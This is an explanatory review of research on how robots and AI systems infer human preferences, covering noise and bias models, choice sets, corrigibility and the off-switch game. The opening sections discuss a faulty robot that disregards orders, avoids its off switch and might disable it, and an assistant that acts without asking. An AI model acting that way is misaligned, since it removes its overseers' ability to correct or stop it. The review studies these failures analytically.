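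In one case out of ten, a programming error flips a sign in the robot's reward function, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 54 to the people it would harm. Both possible values, 2 and 54, exceed the 1 that the safe action offers, so the robot takes the risk whatever the person says. The result is a loss of 50 in one game out of 20, or 2.5 on average, which is more than anyone can gain from a game that goes well.

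Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot can choose whether to respect it. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action first and then shut down any robot that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But this works only if the robot can't avoid situations in which the switch is available. Carey considers two ways to remove its motive for doing so:

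- The designers could reward the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, a robot without the fault shuts down too and achieves nothing.
- They could compensate it for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

As with missing features, the person's competence makes no difference here because the robot can't consider what they are right about. Assuming that people are competent therefore protects them only if the robot's hypothesis space includes a goal that explains their order.

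Carey also doubts that a robot can reliably detect such faults by checking how well it predicts people's orders. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It will see the person order what looks like the same action every time, conclude that its model is perfect, and keep doing the wrong thing.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, so that it still works if the rest of the system is wrong. Later researchers have also tried to make shutdown depend less on what the robot infers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to serve a person's interests, and proposes a method that can be used with any goal. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate goal that takes priority over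 the task. Such a robot will stop even if it thinks the person is incompetent, so it will also stop for the toddler unless its designers restrict who can give orders.

Another limitation of the off-switch game is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the robot might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it could elsewhere and then decide for itself.

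### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

A robot can also have good reason to bypass someone who never makes a mistake, because the person may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained some code to delete files. The code is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

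| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is then 1. The assistant can raise this to 1.75, the best possible average, by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking, which loses 1 or gains 3 equally often.

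Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. Between these extremes, the best assistant may defer less when the person knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks a person who knows only the first digit. If the person knows the full version number, the best assistant asks about one kind of code and runs the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but it would have risen only to 1.17 if the assistant had kept asking every time.

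If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can again leave every decision to them without reducing the payoff. Limited communication is less reliable, because in some games an extra message makes the best assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed these examples to show what is possible, and don't know how often similar situations arise in practice. They also note that the payoffs may leave out things people care about, such as keeping control, so the policy with the highest payoff isn't necessarily the one people should want.

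### Reading an instruction as deliberate

Assuming that people act deliberately can also make a robot easier to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac describe a person and a robot building a structure from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

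Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 20%. The person places a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone building the tall shape alone would do this half the time, so its probability for the wide shape rises only to 33%, and it puts the last block on top. If the person had placed their block on top instead, the robot would also have completed the tall shape. The person can't prevent the mistake with either move, and assuming a higher beta doesn't help, because both moves are equally good ways to start the tall shape.

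By contrast, a robot that assumes the person is signalling concludes that a block at the side must mean the wide shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed a block on top to avoid confusion. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this gives people more control over the robot even if its model of them is wrong.

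That control helps only people who use it. Suppose each correctly placed block earns 1 point, each wrong one loses 1, and 20% of people want the wide shape. If people signal, the robot that expects signals earns 2 points on average and the literal robot earns 1.6. If people don't signal, those who want the tall shape place their block at the side half the time, and the robot that expects signals then builds the wrong shape. Its average falls to 1.2, while the literal robot still earns 1.6. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in calculations and simulations, so it is unclear how many people would choose their moves with the robot's interpretation in mind.

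## The case against choosing a direction

The advice so far places people on a scale from less to more capable. Many human mistakes don't fit on that scale because they err consistently in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. People often underestimate how long a task will take, a bias that psychologists call the planning fallacy.

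When a student writes a draft through the night, a learner that allows only for random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If the learner attributes the late night to impatience, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Researchers who take such cases seriously would rather find out which mistakes people make than choose between overestimating and underestimating them.

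### How to build a bias into a model

Chan and colleagues simulate biased people by altering the Bellman equation, the standard description of how a perfect planner values a situation:

V(s) = max over a of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. The planner considers each action a and each situation s′ that might follow, and weights each outcome by its probability, P. An outcome is worth its immediate reward, r, plus the value of the new situation. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The planner then takes the best action. Each part of the equation can go wrong in its own way:

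| Part | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Choose better actions more often, but not always | Boltzmann noise |
| P | Raise each probability to a power n and rescale | Illusion of control: if n is above 1, the person thinks outcomes are more predictable than they are |
| P | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescale | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if it is negative |
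| r | Compress large gains and losses, and multiply losses by c | Prospect bias, which includes an aversion to losses if c is large |
| + | Replace the sum of rewards with something closer to their maximum | Extremal bias: the person judges an experience by its most intense moment |
| γ | Lower it, or plan only a few steps ahead | Myopia |

Only the first row corresponds to beta. A person can have any of the other biases and still act with perfect consistency.

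### When a noise model is worse than no data

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, and simulated people with each bias. One learner was given the person's bias, while another assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 10. The second learner did much worse, and in some cases its log loss was higher than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior.

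A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. A myopic person can reach a nearby reward worth 2 or a distant one, which the learner's prior makes equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. The person can't see far enough to consider the distant reward, so they always take the near one. If the learner accounts for this, it gets no information about the distant reward from the person's choice, and its log loss is 0.69. If it instead assumes a beta of 10, it assigns almost all its probability to the distant reward being worth 1. Its log loss is then close to 0 if the reward is worth 1 and about 20 if it is worth 4, which averages 10.

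But much of this damage comes from the high beta. In the same example, the average log loss is 1.06 if the learner assumes a beta of 1, and 0.696 if it assumes 0.1. Any learner that assumes a beta of 0 keeps its prior, so the best beta can never be worse on average than ignoring the person. The result from Chan and colleagues shows that a confident noise model can be worse than ignoring the person, but not that a cautious one would be. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting beta helped with some biases.

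A learner doesn't need an exact model of the bias to do better. In Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed a beta of 10. A learner also did better when it assumed a different form of myopia from the person's, using a low discount factor to model someone who planned only a few steps ahead. These comparisons used the same high beta, so they don't show how an approximate model of a bias would compare with a well-chosen noise level.

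### What a mistake can reveal

Biased people can be more informative than perfectly rational ones if the learner understands the bias. With 30 observed steps, every bias in the random problems except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner inferred more than it could from a rational person, but many other strengths made inference harder.

This happens because a rational person may do the same thing under many reward functions. In one small grid world, the rational route always leads around a hole to the larger of two rewards. A person who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so their route shows whether they value it.

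Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars, and the learner must infer which of four weights the driver places on keeping up speed. Before seeing any driving, the learner has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the learner learns almost nothing about it. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cares enough about speed overtakes by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. The learner can then sort the four weights into two groups. The remaining log loss would be ln 2, or 0.693, if each group contained two weights, and 0.824 if one group contained three. The measured values are almost exactly these, so the learner seems to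 have learned only which group the weight is in.

The learner had an accurate model of how far ahead the driver planned. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a designer needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from it in this way. They also suggest that people might be trained to act myopically when they teach robots, but that looks risky in this example because the informative behaviour is leaving the road.

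### Flattening evidence and reversing it

An AI that assumes more noise in people's choices treats those choices as weaker evidence of what they want, so its conclusions stay closer to its prior. If it instead assumes that people have a specific bias, it can draw the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour.

Suppose the student can start six, four or two weeks before the deadline, and the paper actually takes four weeks. They start four weeks before and finish on the deadline. The learner treats two targets as equally likely: finishing two weeks early and finishing two weeks late. It also assumes that the student loses one unit of reward for each week between their target and the date they expect to finish. The table gives the probability that they wanted to finish early.

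| What the learner thinks the student expected | beta = 0.2 | beta = 1 | beta = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks of work (correct forecast) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two weeks of work | 0.57 | 0.87 | Above 0.99 |
| Six weeks of work | 0.43 | 0.13 | Below 0.01 |

The assumed forecast determines which goal the evidence favours, and beta determines only how strongly, so no choice of beta can make up for a wrong forecast.

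The distinction holds exactly for a single choice between two options, where choosing A is evidence for reward functions that rank A higher, whatever positive beta the learner assumes. It can fail when the person makes more than one choice. In the earlier example, where a person got nine out of ten comparisons right, raising the assumed beta from 5 to 10 changed the learner's conclusion from "this person cares" to "this person doesn't care".

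Not every bias reverses the evidence. In the example of the near and distant rewards, under the correct model of myopia, the person's choice gives no evidence about which reward they prefer. The evidence does clearly reverse for one of the simulated people in the study by Shah and colleagues. This person knows that they will give in to temptation, so they take a longer and more dangerous route to avoid passing a small reward. A learner that treats mistakes as random noise would conclude that the person dislikes the small reward, when they take the detour because it attracts them.

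Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result about when a learner that uses the Boltzmann model can still correctly infer what a person should do. Suppose the learner sees enough behaviour to know exactly how often the person takes each action. Its inference will be correct if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. Their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The guarantee fails if a worse action is the most common one in some situation.

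This guarantee covers only the best behaviour. A robot may also need to know how the alternatives compare, for instance if the best one becomes impossible. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model guarantees a correct ranking when beta is wrong, but not under any other misspecification. A model that assumes perfect choices guarantees neither the best behaviour nor a correct ranking if it is misspecified in any way.

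### How much damage a small error can do

If small errors in the model of a person caused only small errors in the inferred reward, designers could improve the model and worry less about the direction of its errors. Hong and Bhatia prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

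The discouraging theorem concerns tasks in which people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to push a lever. For any observations and any model, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. The distance can be at least half the greatest distance between any two candidates. (The paper states this for squared distances, for which the guaranteed fraction should be a quarter.)

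In Hong and Bhatia's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees them pick 1. The learner concludes that the person likes high numbers. The person actually likes low numbers, but has a strong quirk that draws them to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so small that the quirk barely changes their overall behaviour, yet the one observation falls inside it. The proof constructs the quirk around whatever the learner saw. The smaller the interval, the less likely the person is to pick a number in it, so Hong and Bhatia consider the case unlikely in practice.

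The encouraging theorem limits the average error:

average of (distance between inferred and true reward)² ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence

The divergence is between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions for their true reward function. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

1. The learner picks the reward function under which its model best fits the behaviour.
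2. No model can fit better than the person's real probabilities, so the chosen function fits better than the true one by at most the KL divergence.
3. Strong log-concavity means that moving a distance d away from the best-fitting function worsens the fit by at least c × d² / 2. The true function therefore can't be far away.

The bound applies to the squared distance, so the KL divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the guaranteed distance. The bound is also weak if c is small, which happens when behaviour barely changes with the reward. Suppose a person chooses between one option worth 0 and another worth somewhere from 0 to 1. The factor 2/c is about 10 if the learner assumes a beta of 1, but about 440 if it assumes 10 and about 800 if it assumes 0.1, so the guarantee is weak at both extremes.

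Log-concavity roughly requires that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and Bhatia give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best if a reward is worth 0 to 4 or 6 to 10, but not in between.

For myopia, they also bound the KL divergence by a quantity proportional to

|assumed γ − true γ| / ((1 − assumed γ) × (1 − true γ))

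The expression in this bound is the difference between 1/(1 − γ) for the person's true discount factor and for the one the learner assumes, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the person. An overestimate and an underestimate that are off by the same number of steps therefore give the same bound. The bound is lopsided only when the error is measured in the discount factor itself. If the true factor is 0.9, the expression is 90 when the learner assumes 0.99 but only about 5 when it assumes 0.81, although both assumptions are off by 0.09. In steps, the true factor corresponds to 10 and the two assumptions to 100 and about 5. The lopsidedness is therefore not a good reason to assume that people are short-sighted. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the real damage could be much smaller in either direction.

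Hong and Bhatia then collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a craft on a pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-perfect play with this imitation. The more weight the model gave to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred location.

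This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had to infer only one number, and each model moved straight towards the behaviour the researchers treated as the truth. Real improvements may correct one bias but leave another that had been offsetting it.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate's 2024 follow-up) criticises the way Hong and Bhatia measure error, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but make opposite behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible behaviours, using a scale on which 0 means the same ranking, 0.5 means roughly unrelated rankings, and 1 means the opposite ranking.

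By this measure, any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of 0.5 or more. Suppose a reward function gives someone 90 for entering a shop on the way home and −100 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.90 the two cancel out, since 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0. The stop has a value of 1 at 0.89 and −1 at 0.91. A learner that assumes 0.90 therefore can't detect rewards that would matter to a slightly more or less patient person. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 makes the difference 1,000 times as large, so the problem remains even if the error in the discount factor is smaller.

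A wrong belief about how actions work can be just as harmful. Suppose a person walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each move, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an AI can't tell them apart from the person's behaviour. On a dry floor, where the step always goes straight right, the first gives 1 and the second gives −1.

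In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results. The later theorem shows that nothing guarantees this, and that neither overestimating nor underestimating the factor is safe. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they add that the usual discounting formula is doubtful, because behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

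These are worst cases. The shop example needs large rewards that almost cancel out, which few real people are likely to have. A designer who can rule out such reward functions may avoid the problem, but risks excluding the true one. The finding that a wrong beta does no harm is also idealised, since it assumes unlimited data and rewards with no fixed scale.

### Why behaviour can't show which mistakes people make

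Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the obvious remedy, learning people's biases along with their goals, requires more than observing their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

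Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Armstrong and Mindermann give three examples that fit everyone perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

More observations don't help, because all three explanations already predict everything the person will do. Without further assumptions, whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

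Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The three explanations above are about as short as any can be. Worse, every sensible explanation has an opposite of nearly the same length, which reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner seek the lowest reward. A shopper who loves flashy packaging and chooses well would buy the same peanuts as one who hates it and chooses badly.

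They also argue that the explanation people would accept is much longer than these. It would have to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem of the opposite explanation doesn't depend on it.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, which the paper calls normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could derive these beliefs from behaviour alone. A designer has to give an AI such assumptions too.

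### Learning the mistakes from examples

Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions that might be enough. One learner was given the simulated person's reward function in 7,000 examples. It used these to learn how the person planned, then inferred the unknown rewards in 1,000 more. The other learner was given none of the rewards but assumed the person was close to optimal. It began with a neural network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

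The people navigated 14-by-14 grids. One planned perfectly, and five were impatient, myopic, or overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The table shows how much of the maximum reward each learner could earn by acting on what it inferred, averaged over the people in each group.

| Learner | Without noise | With noise | All |
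|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, starting near optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assumes near-perfect planning, calculated exactly | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

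Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming either perfect planning or noise. But the neural network was an imperfect planner, and for the person who planned perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98.1%, about ten percentage points more than either learner that adapted to the person. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

The learner with no starting assumption shows the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The rewards it inferred were almost worthless, yet it predicted people's behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal.

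### Why a direction may still be needed

The same table supports a reply to this case. The learner that knew no rewards succeeded only because it began by assuming that people are competent. This assumption is a crude choice of direction, because it rules out the explanation that people reliably do the opposite of what they want.

The table also suggests that the amount of noise can matter more than the kind of bias. The exact learner in the last row ignored every bias and still earned 87.5% or more with each of the noiseless people. It did badly only when the people were also noisy, earning less than 9% with two of them. These maps made learning easier, because a biased person who eventually reached the best square still revealed where it was. A task with many temptations would probably give a different result.

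A designer who doesn't know which way a bias leans may also be right to have the learner give the evidence less weight. Suppose the learner thinks the student was equally likely to have expected two weeks of work or six. At a beta of 1, the two readings cancel out, and the probability that the student wanted to finish early is 0.50. If the learner knows that people usually underestimate, and gives underestimation an 80% chance, the probability rises to 0.72. Even rough knowledge of a bias is useful, but without it the learner should stay close to its prior, much as it would with a low beta.

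The two approaches differ once a person repeats the same choice. Suppose someone picks A over B 20 times, and the learner is deciding between two reward functions, one that gives A a point more than B and one that does the reverse. A learner that assumes a beta of 0.5 puts the probability that the person prefers A at more than 99.99%, because it treats each choice as separate evidence. Another learner allows a 30% chance that this person has a bias that consistently makes them choose the worse option. However many times it sees the choice, its confidence never rises above 70%. A low beta therefore protects against an unknown bias mainly when the learner has seen little behaviour, and less as the same mistake recurs.

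## Does a longer list of assumed options make the learner more confident?

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot becomes overconfident if it assumes people had options they didn't have. By contrast, Freedman and colleagues measured overconfidence in their robots when the list of assumed options was too short, and underconfidence when it was too long. The conflict matters because part of the argument for a short list is that it keeps the robot cautious.

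### Same measure, different beta

Confidence means the same thing in both papers. A robot is overconfident if its posterior has lower entropy than it would have had with the person's real list of options. The papers subtract the two entropies in opposite orders, which changes only the sign of the difference.

In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, when the person had the best option, the average difference was +0.256 (overconfident) if the robot's list left out some of the person's options and −0.256 (underconfident) if it included extra ones. The standard error is about 0.05, so this result is much more certain than the differences in regret from the same experiments. Robots whose lists were too long also tended to be underconfident when the person lacked the best option.

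The papers differ in the beta the robot assumes. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof lets beta tend to infinity for both the person and the robot. Freedman and colleagues' simulated person also chooses perfectly, but their robot uses a fixed, finite beta, whose value they don't report. Their robot therefore underestimates how reliable the person is even when it has the right list. In their results, "overconfident" means more confident than the robot with the right list. An "overconfident" robot may still be less confident than a perfect chooser's choices justify.

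### What one extra option can do

Suppose a person can choose a or b and picks a. The robot assumes a beta of 1 and starts with even odds between two reward functions. Reward 1 assigns 1 to a and 0 to b, while reward 2 assigns 0 to a and 1 to b. With the correct list of options, the robot gives reward 1 a probability of 0.73 after seeing the choice. The table shows what happens if it wrongly adds a third option, d.

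| Value of d under reward 1 | Value of d under reward 2 | Probability of reward 1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no third option) | | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

An extra option can make the robot more or less confident, depending on which reward function makes that option attractive. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, derive a rule for economists who face the same problem with the same formula. In the notation used here, it is

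P(c | r, long list) = P(c | r, short list) × π(r)

π(r) is the probability that someone with reward function r, offered the long list, would choose something that is also on the short one. In the second row of the table, π is 0.60 for reward 1 and 0.91 for reward 2. Someone with reward 1 would often have taken d, so the fact that the person didn't take it counts against reward 1.

This shows where the proof needs an infinite beta. At any beta, a longer list lowers the probability of the person's choice under every reward function. But the posterior depends on the ratios between those probabilities, and those ratios can rise or fall. With an infinite beta, each probability is either 1 or 0, so extra options can only rule reward functions out.

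The two extremes of beta also compare the person's choice with different things. When beta is close to 0, the logarithm of P(c | r) is approximately

beta × (r(c) − average reward on the list) − ln(number of options)

When beta is large, it is approximately

−beta × (best reward on the list − r(c))

Adding an option can raise or lower the average value of the options, but it can't lower the highest value. With a beta of 5, adding the option worth 0.9 under reward 1 and −1 under reward 2 reduces the probability of reward 1 only from 0.993 to 0.989, because someone with reward 1 would still prefer a.

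### Why beta is only part of the explanation

Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated people of varying reliability, and the robot that assumed every path was possible was still overconfident. Either result is therefore possible when beta is finite.

The last two rows of the table suggest another reason for the difference. Suppose reward 1 is the true one and the robot wrongly assumes the person could have chosen d. If d is worth 2, the robot ends up unsure because the person didn't take it. If d is worth 4, the robot becomes 82% sure of the wrong reward function, which makes it more confident than it was with the right list.

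Jonnavittula and Losey's simulated people had handicaps that kept them from much better paths, which may have made the robot confident in a wrong conclusion. Freedman and colleagues drew their lists at random from paths that were each best under some reward function, so the extra paths may often have been about as good as the one the person chose. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Adding a copy of an existing option also changes the result, even though it gives the person no new kind of choice. If d is an exact copy of a, the probability of reward 1 falls from 0.73 to 0.67, and if d is a copy of b, it rises to 0.79. This happens because the Boltzmann formula counts every copy separately, so *LESS is More* (2020) proposes a model for robots that treats similar paths more like a single option. A robot that uses the ordinary formula can draw a different conclusion about a person just because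 a designer divided the possible paths more finely.

Confidence is also a poor predictor of harm. Freedman and colleagues' overconfident robots with short lists lost little reward on average. The robot watching someone who considered only paths ending at the goal did much worse, even though it was underconfident (entropy difference −0.614). Knowing which paper is right about confidence in a given task therefore doesn't tell us which list leads to better behaviour.

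### What economists found with the same formula

Economists often have to guess which products a shopper considered. Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. The true strength of people's response to one feature of the options was 2. The researchers then estimated this number with a model that assumed everyone always had all five options.

| Who lacked options | Average estimate (true value 2) |
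|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.01 |
| 10% of people lacked one at random | 1.78 |
| 50% of people lacked one at random | 1.28 |
| 30% of people lacked three at random | 0.86 |

The imaginary options made people seem to care less than they did. The same data could also mean that people chose carelessly, since beta and the size of the rewards can't be separated in this model. A robot that fits beta while using too long a list may therefore become more cautious, which is another way a long list can reduce confidence.

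The size of the error also depended on which options were missing. When 10% of people lacked their favourite, the estimate was too low by 0.35 if the favourite was only slightly better than the next best, and by 0.74 if it was much better. The rule above explains the difference. If people would rarely have chosen the imaginary options under any plausible reward function, π is close to 1 for all of those functions, and including the imaginary options does little harm.

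In *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, Guevara (2026) tested longer lists by simulating 1,000 people who each considered ten out of 100 options, then estimating how much weight they gave one feature relative to another. The estimate was off by 32% on average when the model included all 100 options, compared with 0.8% when it included only the ten each person had considered.

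Guevara also built short lists from what each person had chosen before. With five past choices plus the current one, the average error was 4.6%, which could be due to chance, even though most lists contained three options or fewer. The short lists made all preferences look weaker than they were, but kept their relative strengths roughly right. The method worked only if the options' features stayed the same from one choice to the next. When the features changed, the error was 13% with five past choices and fell to 1% only with 40, when three quarters of the lists were complete.

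Real people often seem to overlook options. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examines households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim they would pay themselves. More than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if they had not considered every deductible on offer. According to a 2019 preprint of the same study, the method assumes only that each household considered some minimum number of options. Guevara notes that such methods usually narrow preferences to a range instead of giving a single estimate.

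These results favour short lists, but for robots it also matters how the list is built. In their survey, Crawford and colleagues treated any list as safe if it contained only real options. In a correction to the survey, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) add that the method for building the list must be equally likely to produce that list whichever option on it the person had chosen. Otherwise the list carries information about the choice that the ordinary formula doesn't account for.

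Jonnavittula and Losey's method doesn't meet this condition, because it builds the list from the demonstration. If a novice spills 75% of the coffee, the robot adds simpler paths that spill more. If the novice had spilled everything, nothing would have led the robot to add the 75% path. For the same reason, the method can misread an expert who tilts a jug on purpose. The problem may be small in practice, since Crawford and colleagues' simulations showed little bias from lists that broke the condition. But those lists came from past purchases, not from a search for worse alternatives.

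### Which options to add

The two papers' practical advice may be easier to reconcile than their results on confidence. In Freedman and colleagues' worst case, the robot assumes the person had better options that were never available and leaves out the worse ones they rejected. A long list helps by restoring the rejected options. Jonnavittula and Losey's method also adds options that are probably worse than what the person did. This suggests that designers should include plausible worse alternatives under either approach, and that which options they assume may matter more than how many. Neither paper tests this inference.

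In the coffee example, the novice can spill 75% or 100% and chooses 75%, and the robot assumes a beta of 5. The table shows how the probability of "keep it upright" depends on which paths the robot includes besides the one it saw.

| Better paths wrongly included | Without the 100% path | With the 100% path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 50% spill | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 25% and 50% spill | 0.08 | 0.22 |
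| 0%, 25% and 50% spill | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Adding the worse path improves the robot's conclusion in every row, but it doesn't make a long list safe. With all three paths on the list, the robot still believes the novice wanted a spill, because a single better path that the novice couldn't produce is enough to cancel the benefit. Lists of the same length can also lead to very different conclusions. With two paths, the probability that the novice wanted a spill is 0.78 if the second is the 100% path and 0.22 if it is the 50% path.

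A designer could try to compensate by adding many worse paths. With all three better paths on the list, about 18 slightly different ways of spilling the whole cup would bring the robot back to even odds. But the designer could then get almost any conclusion from the robot by changing the number of near-copies.

The advice is also circular, because an option is worse only according to the person's true reward function, which the robot is trying to learn. If the designer assumes that clumsier paths are worse, the robot will tend to conclude that people dislike clumsiness. This is usually a reasonable guess about someone struggling with a joystick, but it is an assumption about what people want as well as what they can do. A designer could base it on observations of the paths people produce when they are distracted or have less time, which would at least be paths they can produce.

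No later study seems to have tested the idea directly. The closest is *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), from the same laboratory as Jonnavittula and Losey. In it, Mehta and Losey trained neural networks to score what a person did above slightly altered versions of the same movement. In simulations and a user study, their robot learned tasks more accurately than robots using earlier methods. However, the robots differed in several other ways, including whether they relied on a fixed list of features, so the results don't isolate the effect of the altered movements. A direct test would keep the number of options fixed and vary whether the added ones were better or worse than what the person did.

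Some recent methods use the list differently or do without one. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), the robot treats actions close to the one the person took as things the person may have meant to do. The designer sets how far from the observed action the robot may look, and so must still judge how much people's actions differ from their intentions. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with people whose controls prevent them from showing the best way to do a task. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal, which lets it find a better route without estimating which other routes the person could have shown.

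## When people know less than the learner assumes

People can't choose an option they have never heard of, so their ignorance can mislead a learner in the same way an overly long list of options can. But people also hold false beliefs about options they do know, and no list of options can represent those beliefs.

### Not knowing and being wrong

Suppose a learner starts with even odds on whether a diner prefers café V or café N, then sees the diner go to V. If the diner knows of both cafés and picks their favourite 90% of the time, the probability that they prefer V rises to 0.90.

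Now suppose there was only an even chance that the diner knew of N, and that a diner who didn't know of it would always go to V. Someone who prefers V then goes to V with probability 0.95 (half of 0.9 plus half of 1), and someone who would prefer N goes to V with probability 0.55. The probability that the diner prefers V is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55), or 0.63.

Allowing for this kind of ignorance can lower the probability towards 0.50, but never below it. A definite false belief, like a bias, can reverse the conclusion. If the diner confused the two cafés and went to V thinking it was N, the probability that they prefer V is only 0.10.

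The table shows the average log loss after one visit, if half of all diners prefer each café. Ignoring the diner would give 0.69.

| What the learner assumes | Diner knows both | Diner knows only V | Diner has confused them |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know both | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.08 |
| Even chance that they don't know N | 0.42 | 0.73 | 1.52 |
| They have confused them | 2.08 | 1.20 | 0.33 |

A learner that allows for ignorance does 0.09 worse if the diner knew both cafés and 0.47 better if they knew only V. Assuming a particular false belief is much riskier. It works very well if the diner has that belief, but is far worse than ignoring the diner if they don't.

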